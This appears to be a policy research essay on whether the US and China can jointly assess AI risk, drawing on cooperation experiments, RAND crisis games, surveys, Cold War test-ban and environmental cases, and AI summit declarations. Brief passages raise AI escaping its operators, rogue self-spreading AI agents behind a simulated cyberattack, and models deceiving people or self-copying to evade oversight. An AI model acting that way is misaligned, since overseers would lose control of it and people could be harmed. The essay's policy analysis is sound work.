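An AI threshold might be the level of capability at which a system can escape its operators, or the amount of safety work needed to prevent that. Nobody can locate either with nearly the precision the students needed. If governments behaved like the students, they would agree that the danger is real, promise restraint and then deliver less than they promised.

A shared assessment could help by narrowing the range, but the 2014 results suggest that narrowing it partway may not be enough. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 tripled the share of students who kept their pledges, but every group still failed. Vague warnings still have some value. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews this research and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face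 none.

The size of the loss also matters more than the 2012 results suggest. The tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If a catastrophe had cost each student €150, the formula would put the limit at about 158 chips, and cooperation could survive even the widest range in the experiment. Governments might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty if they believed an AI catastrophe would cost them far more than precautions. But they would have to agree on that comparison, whereas the experimenters told the students the costs and the odds.

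The chip game also differs from AI in that one student's extra chips could make up for another's missing ones, whereas a single uncontrolled AI system may be enough to cause a disaster.

Students playing once for a few euros are a poor model of governments with military rivals, domestic critics and companies to protect, so their successes are weak evidence that the United States and China could cooperate. Their failures are more informative, because these students had no history of hostility and still could not cooperate when the threshold was too uncertain. Better relations between rival governments would not by themselves remove that uncertainty.

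Cultural differences seem to be less of a barrier to cooperation than one might expect. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication encouraged people who were already inclined to cooperate but had no effect on determined free riders.

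### A race against one rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe an experiment that is closer to competition over AI. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won a prize.

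Unsafe choices earned players more immediately but raised the risk that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that cautious people would make safer choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

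The opponent's behavior mattered more. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence is weaker and depends on how the analysis is set up. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

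In this game, a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risks, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. The experiment therefore cannot show how rivals respond to a disaster that would hit both. It does suggest that telling a competitor how dangerous its own shortcuts are may change little while it can see its rival taking shortcuts. A government in that position would probably want evidence about its rival's conduct as well as an agreed estimate of the risk.

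Researchers have since run similar races with AI models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that a model that could repeat the rules did not always keep track of the race, and that presenting the same situation in an equivalent form could change its later choices. This makes such models poor substitutes for people, and even poorer ones for governments.

### Officials in simulated crises

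Crisis simulations use more realistic players but lack a controlled comparison. The American research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI emergency. Girven, a RAND researcher, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of the later sessions, which concerned an AI-designed virus and had 119 participants, including senior officials.

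*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four game sessions with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. The scenario most relevant to cooperation with China begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are still spreading.

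The players' attitude to China depended on whom they blamed. If Beijing had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with Beijing to lock down networks. They saw that the United States could hardly do both. Players in every session recommended that the government improve its ability to trace such attacks, so that it could choose a response without relying on China's word.

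This is some evidence for the shared-danger claim, since the players wanted to work with a rival as soon as they believed that both countries faced the same threat. But they all played on the American side, so the game didn't test whether a Chinese leader would believe the American account. A government that suspects a trick would be much harder to bring into cooperation than players who already want it.

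In another scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), within 12 months. An American company then says it has achieved AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, across six sessions, players who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

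The split matches the theoretical prediction that leaders will prefer to race if they think they can win safely. It does not show that beliefs about danger caused the players' recommendations, since people who already favour cooperation with China may find warnings about AI more convincing. Predd and colleagues also do not say how many players took each position.

### What publics and students think

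Surveys reach far more people than experiments or exercises, but most measure attitudes to AI in general. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) covered 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), which draws on several international surveys, found that Southeast Asians were the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it.

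More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans, according to Stanford figures cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article cautions that Chinese enthusiasm may partly reflect a fear of being left behind among people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The answers also reveal little about how the two publics would judge a particular danger, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it might cause a catastrophe.

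The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024) reports the answers of 1,028 Chinese students at Peking and Tsinghua, two of the country's most selective universities. Asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, the students ranked AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet 60.7 percent said that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and about 26 percent thought it would be safe regardless.

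Many of these students evidently saw a need for cooperation but did not consider AI a leading threat to human survival. The wording of the questions also affected the results. When the students ranked their worries about AI alone, existential risk came third, after surveillance and misinformation. In an online discussion of the *Survey*, one of its organisers said that the answers were anonymous but that respondents had given their accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, to be paid. This may have made some of them cautious, although the organiser had the impression that they were not worried. The students also answered in 2024, before much of the progress that has since made severe risks easier to imagine.

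### What researchers and officials think

Differences in wording also explain much of the apparent disagreement among AI researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half gave a probability of 5 percent or more. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many questions seemed to assume the existential threat.

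Another survey asked researchers to describe in their own words what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named existential risk, and presents this as a correction to media hype. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and worry more about harms that are already happening. The 5 percent estimate is more useful for a shared risk assessment, because governments need to know how likely a danger is as well as where it ranks among people's concerns. By the arithmetic of Milinski's game, a 5 percent chance of losing everything would justify precautions that cost up to 5 percent of what is at stake.

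Much less survey evidence comes from China, and almost none of it covers the specialists and officials whose views would matter most in negotiations. Outsiders know Chinese specialists' views mainly from their public statements. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three prominent figures, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Their positions show that concern about AI risk extends to the top of Chinese research. But they were selected partly because they speak about safety more than most, so their statements cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. Nor can any of them commit the Chinese government to a view of the danger.

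## Historical cases of rivals assessing a danger together

Rival governments have assessed dangers together with weapons and state secrets at stake. For each case below, it helps to know how much the governments trusted each other at the start, who made the assessment, what anyone could check, and what agreement followed.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive debris fell far from the test sites. Both superpowers accepted the need to discuss a ban, but Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, show that the two governments disagreed about whether the ban or the controls should come first. Washington wanted a system of controls before signing anything because it feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could test in secret, while Moscow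 wanted the ban first because it feared that inspectors would spy.

In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists study the technical side of a nuclear test ban before diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. Soviet officials thought a treaty would follow almost automatically, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible. Eisenhower (1958) specified in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers* that the experts would meet "without commitment as to the final decision" on testing.

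Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the CIA, Scoville recalls that many members of the American delegation arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban so that it could test in secret while the West stopped.

The experts found underground tests the hardest to detect. Sound waves, radio signals and debris reveal an explosion in the air, but a deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. In 1958 the experts accepted one way of telling the two apart, which was to check whether the ground at distant stations first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every station, while an earthquake also pulls in some directions, so the ground first moves down at some stations. Western experts wanted clear readings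 from at least five stations before they would rule out an explosion. These conclusions were all based on a single underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier explosion of 1957 (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify.

| Design | Control posts on land | Intended performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | 1 kiloton, with help from existing earthquake stations |
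| American | About 650 | 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British compromise | 160 to 170 | 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |

The conference recommended the British design. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union. The network would still leave unidentified 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of 5 kilotons or more, and inspectors would have to visit those sites.

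Soviet scientists conceded several points when the evidence contradicted them. They had proposed long detection ranges for sound waves, based on theory. Three Western scientists reviewed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and found that the ranges were much shorter, and the Soviet delegation accepted the Western text with minor changes. It also accepted sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board and, in principle, inspections on the ground.

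According to Scoville, every Western representative who discussed the matter left Geneva no longer believing that Moscow planned to cheat. Soviet scientists had kept asking for a network that could detect 1-kiloton explosions, and a government planning secret tests would have preferred a weaker one. This is good evidence that a joint assessment can change what rivals believe about each other. But those who changed their minds were delegates rather than heads of government, and the Soviet concessions placed no burden on Moscow until someone built a control post, which no one ever did.

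The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that its conclusions mattered more because Soviet experts shared them. He offered to negotiate a treaty and to stop nuclear testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same.

The experts had agreed on how well governments could check a ban but left open whether a government could veto an inspection. Scoville recalls that they argued at length about whether a country could shield an explosion to suppress its radio signal. According to Richards and Zavales, critics such as the physicist Edward Teller still complained that the conference had not discussed deliberate evasion. The experts did not assess the danger from fallout, which a United Nations committee with American and Soviet members reviewed that year.

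### How new data reopened the finding

Before the treaty negotiations began on 31 October, all three nuclear powers hurried through more tests. Several underground explosions in the American series, Hardtack II, produced seismic signals only about 60 percent as strong as the Rainier data had suggested. The first movement of the ground was also harder to read. American seismologists concluded that the Geneva findings about 5-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons.

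The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how senior officials dealt with this in December 1958. They agreed that they had to reopen the question and decided to show the data to the Soviet delegation before announcing it at home, although some reporters already knew about it. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, accepted the risk of a leak "for the sake of good faith with the Soviets". James Wadsworth, the chief negotiator, expected Soviet officials to be suspicious at first but thought they would then probably accept the data.

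Soviet diplomats remained suspicious and for months refused to consider the data, arguing that the instruments differed from those in the Geneva report. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, proposed that setting off an explosion in a huge underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of 300. Soviet officials asked why a government that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. An American panel soon estimated that the likely reduction was about a factor of ten.

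Seismologists from both sides finally examined the data together in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructs the meeting from its transcripts. The Soviet scientists left out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where they considered measurements unreliable. The Americans kept them. Each side then fitted a formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

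American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The table compares the results with a 1981 formula for the Nevada test site, M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which Richards and Zavales quote.

| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada formula, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

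The two delegations nearly agreed about large explosions and disagreed most about small ones, for which they had the least data. This disagreement mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The later formula lies between the two, but the comparison is rough because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use.

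Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Yet the transcripts contain no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and Washington had not instructed its experts to disagree. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory even though it made a ban harder to achieve. Honest scientists could split this way because the data allowed more than one reading, and each delegation preferred the reading that guarded against what its government feared more, which was a missed explosion for Washington and a lost treaty for Moscow.

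Some American fears turned out to be greatly exaggerated. The seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

### The partial ban of 1963

Research gradually narrowed the dispute over inspections. The United States spent heavily on seismology after 1959, and by 1962 its scientists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. American negotiators reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. Seismologists could not settle the remaining difference, because it depended on how much foreign access Moscow would tolerate and how much uncertainty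 the US Senate would accept.

Meanwhile, the pause in testing collapsed at the end of August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It then began a large series of tests for which it had obviously been preparing. Scoville had correctly predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught breaking one. The four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

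The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more willing to compromise. In July 1963 they agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. The treaty provided for no control posts or inspectors, because each government expected to detect the banned tests with its own instruments.

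This outcome fits the shared-danger claim better than the other two. Both governments feared nuclear war and faced public alarm about fallout, and they banned the tests that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Distrust prevented an agreement on tests that required access to check, as the trust-first claim would predict. The experts' work in 1958 helped show which tests could be monitored from outside, but the goodwill it created did not last once the next round of data arrived.

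The treaty did not ban underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the following three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests as well as Washington had demanded in 1963. With the network that the experts recommended in 1958, they could have done about ten times better than Washington's standard.

### Twenty years of seismic trials

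After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences would never produce a system for monitoring nuclear tests. Their idea led the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up an Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, with members from NATO countries, the Soviet bloc and neutral states (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). The conference renewed the group's mandate several times, and the group worked until 1996. Its task was to design an international exchange of seismic data, and it left the question of whether to ban tests to the diplomats.

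The group divided the data into two levels. Stations would routinely send a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. They would send full recordings, which others could analyze themselves, only when a country asked about a particular event. The group then tested the system in three worldwide trials (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*).

| Trial | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
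|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Summaries | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Summaries and sections of recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 133, with 60 countries taking part by the end | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | Arlington only |

The first trial took place during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, so governments that deeply distrusted each other could evidently run a modest technical exchange. Ringdal and colleagues, who took part in the group's work, remember that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and that for years Soviet experts stayed away from workshops outside Geneva. This changed quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings, and in May 1987 Soviet experts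 toured Norway's seismic facilities.

Soviet cooperation widened suddenly under a new leader. If the joint work had been building trust, cooperation would probably have widened gradually over those ten years, so the sudden change counts against the assessment-first claim. The earlier work was still useful, because the scientists already had a tested design when the politics changed.

Seismologists also helped resolve a dispute over whether Moscow was breaking a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Some in the United States suspected it was, because seismic waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan were so strong. The waves were strong partly because the rock there is older and more stable than the ground under Nevada, which absorbs much of an explosion's energy. In 1988 each country let the other take measurements at its test site during an explosion.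 The two explosions had similar yields, but the Soviet one registered almost two magnitudes higher at one group of Norwegian instruments. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the dispute over yields then ended.

In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a monitoring network based largely on the group's design. The treaty's secretariat collects and distributes the data, and each government judges for itself whether another has broken the rules, so governments can use the system without trusting an international body to reach a verdict. Although scientists had solved most of the problem of checking compliance, the treaty has never entered into force, because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

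### Measuring air pollution across the blocs

The two Cold War blocs also studied acid rain together, a danger unrelated to weapons. Sulphur from power stations and factories was drifting across Europe and killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, and the countries downwind could not stop it alone. The UN's economic commission for Europe explains that the need to compare measurements led to a joint monitoring programme, EMEP, in 1977 (UNECE, 2019). Stations in both blocs sampled the air and rain, and modelling centres in Moscow and Oslo calculated where the pollution came from.

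Two years later, as UN Today recounts, 32 states from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It set no fixed cuts, and it let governments report either their emissions on a map grid or only the amount of pollution that crossed their borders. A state that chose the second option did not have to reveal where its industry was or how much each area produced. Its neighbours could still check its reports against their own air measurements.

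*Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), a New York University summary of research by the historian Rachel Rothschild, credits the programme with furthering détente, the relaxation of tension between the blocs. This is plausible, but détente was already under way. In 1975, at Helsinki, 35 states had signed a general agreement on European security and cooperation that also called for a programme to monitor air pollution. So some political trust existed before the measurements began, though the measurements may have increased it.

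The next step depended less on trust than on costs. In 1985 a group of countries including the Soviet Union promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 percent. Britain, the United States and Poland did not sign. Britain had friendly relations with the Scandinavian countries that were asking it to act, but it sent much more sulphur abroad than it received and did not want to pay for cleaner power stations.

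### Ozone

The main rivals in the dispute over the ozone layer were political allies. American and European companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1974, scientists suspected that these chemicals destroyed ozone. Some European officials thought the United States wanted controls because American companies were ahead in developing substitutes. Several national bodies had published their own assessments, and a government could quote whichever suited it.

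NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies brought together about 150 scientists from 11 countries for an international assessment of the ozone layer, published in 1986. The assessment gave negotiators a common account of the evidence. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Soviet Union signed later that year.

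When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the science was still incomplete. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it. The governments therefore required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Stronger findings soon followed, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production almost entirely. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

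Each country reports its own CFC production, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. In 2019 they used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without needing China's permission or having to trust its statistics. Emissions then fell.

Ozone is the best evidence that a shared assessment leads to action, and Haas used it as a leading example of experts' influence on policy. It was also an easy case in some ways, because a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In terms of the assurance game, cooperating soon became more profitable than exploiting others' cooperation.

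### Biological weapons

Rivals agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 without any means of checking compliance. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectors and required no declarations. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the main suspect had a veto. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because officials thought such weapons had little military value, so the US government believed it was giving up little by joining.

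The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The programme grew during détente, so the best relations with Washington in decades did not protect the treaty's other parties from the violation.

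In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors presented that explanation in the United States in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, found it plausible. After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed that most of them were downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

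The scientists in the 1988 exchange met in apparent good faith, but the exchange still spread a false account because one government controlled the evidence. The same could happen if a government explained an AI incident without letting others see the system's records. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to detect cheating and would expose secrets from its defence programmes and drug companies.

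### Climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has gone further than any other body in getting governments to accept scientific findings, and several proposals for international AI panels draw on it. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists review published research and answer comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while the scientists make sure that each sentence still agrees with the full report.

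Like other joint reviews of published research, the panel's work doesn't require governments to reveal secrets. But governments approve the summary line by line, which gives each of them some influence over what it leaves out. In 2014 delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary because they might have affected the next round of climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments accept without editing each line.

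The United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia approved the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change over many years, including the 2021 conclusion that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, under which each country sets its own target. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the panel, but agreeing about the danger clearly did not lead governments to act on the scale it required. Distrust explains part of this, since each country fears that others will benefit from its sacrifices, but the cost of replacing fossil fuels explains at least as much.

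A government can also withdraw its acceptance even when the science has not weakened. American officials stayed away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025, and on 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. American researchers can still contribute as authors, and a group of American universities has organised nominations, so the panel loses more official backing than expertise.

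### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trust beforehand | Who made the assessment | What others could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Very little | Scientists chosen by governments | Tests in the air from a distance; underground tests poorly | Partial test ban, 1963 |
| Seismic experts, 1976–96 | Little until about 1986 | Ad hoc group of government-appointed experts, renewed for 20 years | Shared recordings of seismic waves | Full test ban, 1996, not in force |
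| Air pollution, from 1977 | Some, during détente | Joint stations and modelling centres | Pollution crossing borders | Convention in 1979, cuts from 1985 |
| Ozone, 1986–87 | High among Western states, despite commercial suspicion | International team of scientists | CFCs in the air | Montreal Protocol, later tightened |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Some, during détente | No joint assessment | Almost nothing | Ban, secretly broken |
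| Climate, from 1988 | Mixed | Scientists, with governments approving summaries | Published research and the atmosphere | Agreements, but rising emissions |

In these cases, the states' ability to check on each other is a better guide to the results than how much they trusted each other. States with little mutual trust banned the nuclear tests they could detect, and the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban while relations were improving. Even good measurements may achieve little when action is expensive, as with climate change.

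However, these six cases cannot establish a general rule. People remember them because an agreement or a scandal made them famous, and talks that failed quietly before producing a report are missing. Several cases also overlap because they involved the same two superpowers and sometimes the same scientists. The dangers were also easier to measure than most AI dangers. Instruments can record an explosion or the sulphur in rain, but not how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

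Like AI, nuclear technology was both a military and a commercial asset. It was of the highest military importance and was used in power stations. The superpowers still discussed how to detect nuclear tests, even though testing was central to the design of new weapons. In 1961 Washington even offered to seek a change in American law so that Soviet officials could inspect the inside of nuclear devices used in seismic research. This precedent answers an objection a sceptic might raise, that governments will guard what they know about AI much more closely than what they knew about ozone and acid rain, which were never commercial or military assets.

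That reply only partly answers the objection. The superpowers could discuss detection because a nuclear explosion sends signals across borders even if the country responsible wants to hide it. A dangerous experiment on an AI model may leave no trace outside the data centre. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons and employed the people who tested them, whereas most of the evidence about advanced AI is held by private companies, which compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals.

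## Declarations and summit commitments on AI

Between November 2023 and July 2026, governments discussed the dangers of AI at four international summits and a United Nations conference. Each summit ended with a declaration that governments could sign. Signing is the least demanding kind of shared risk assessment, but the signatories and the wording they accepted show how much rival governments were willing to agree on in public.

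### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that might not follow human intentions.

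The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration stated clearly how bad the harm from AI could be but did not estimate how likely it was. They promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. They promised much less on policy. Each country would write its own rules, and the signatories accepted that these might differ with "national circumstances".

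Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor at the time. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But both governments were also trying to stop relations from getting worse, and Biden and Xi met in California two weeks after the summit. The declaration is therefore evidence that rivals can sign a common warning while they distrust each other, though these two signed when tensions were easing slightly.

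A smaller group met on the second day. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the United States, Britain, eight other countries and the European Union agreed with ten AI companies to work together on testing the next generation of models. They would test for dangers to national security and public safety before and after release. Governments would share the results where it was safe and cooperate with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

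China joined the general warning but not the plan for testing. This is what we would expect if trust had to come first, since testing reveals more than a declaration does. However, none of the ten companies was Chinese, so Chinese officials would have helped test other countries' models without opening any Chinese models to testing. Even a government that trusted Beijing might have objected to that.

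### Seoul, May 2024

The ten countries that had agreed on testing at Bletchley, together with the European Union, signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in South Korea. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) contains this declaration and two other texts. One is a statement of intent in which the same leaders discussed sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They wanted a network of "key partners" to do this work. The leaders' declaration also calls for promoting "democratic values", wording that Beijing would have found awkward to sign.

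The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, which describes severe risks more precisely than any of the other summit declarations. The ministers were concerned about models that could give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

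China signed none of the Seoul texts. Its absence from the ministers' statement, which the law firm Freshfields notes, is more surprising than its absence from the others, because the ministers did not mention democratic values and the signatories went well beyond American allies to include India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. China's reasons are unclear. It may have distrusted the process or had little to gain from it, since the ministers planned to work through AI safety institutes and China did not yet have one.

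Most of the Seoul signatories were on far better terms with each other than the United States and China were. They had nine months to produce their proposals on thresholds, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Distrust between rivals cannot explain this failure. Even friendly governments evidently find it hard to agree on how dangerous a model must be before someone has to act.

### The companies' commitments

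At the start of the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies made promises of their own, which the British government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Each company would assess the risks of its models throughout their development and use, set thresholds for severe risks, and explain how it planned to stay below them. The strictest promise was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds (quoted in MLex, 2025). The companies were to publish their plans before the Paris summit.

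Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added more companies to the list, and MLex reports that a significant number were Chinese, including MiniMax. American and Chinese companies had therefore accepted the same rule about when to stop, although the Chinese government had signed nothing at Seoul.

The companies could make these commitments without trusting each other because each chose its own thresholds. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition. Two companies could both meet their commitments while accepting very different levels of danger. A company whose model was approaching a threshold could also move the threshold.

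It was easy to check later whether companies had published a plan. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published plans in March 2025, a month after the deadline. None was Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the best-known Chinese plan with the consultancy Concordia AI. Checking whether a company follows its plan is much harder, because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

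Companies made further commitments in New Delhi in February 2026, mainly about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. According to TIME, these commitments "made no overt mention" of the earlier summits' efforts.

### Paris, February 2025

The American and British governments refused to sign the Paris statement, but China signed it. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union. The signatories called for AI that was sustainable and "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, but they did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. A note above the text, as reproduced in *AI Action Summit* (Digital Watch, 2025), restricts the statement to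 civil uses of AI.

The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Vice President JD Vance came closest to an explanation in a speech to the summit (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that American AI must not become a tool for censorship. He also warned other countries against buying technology from authoritarian regimes, apparently meaning China.

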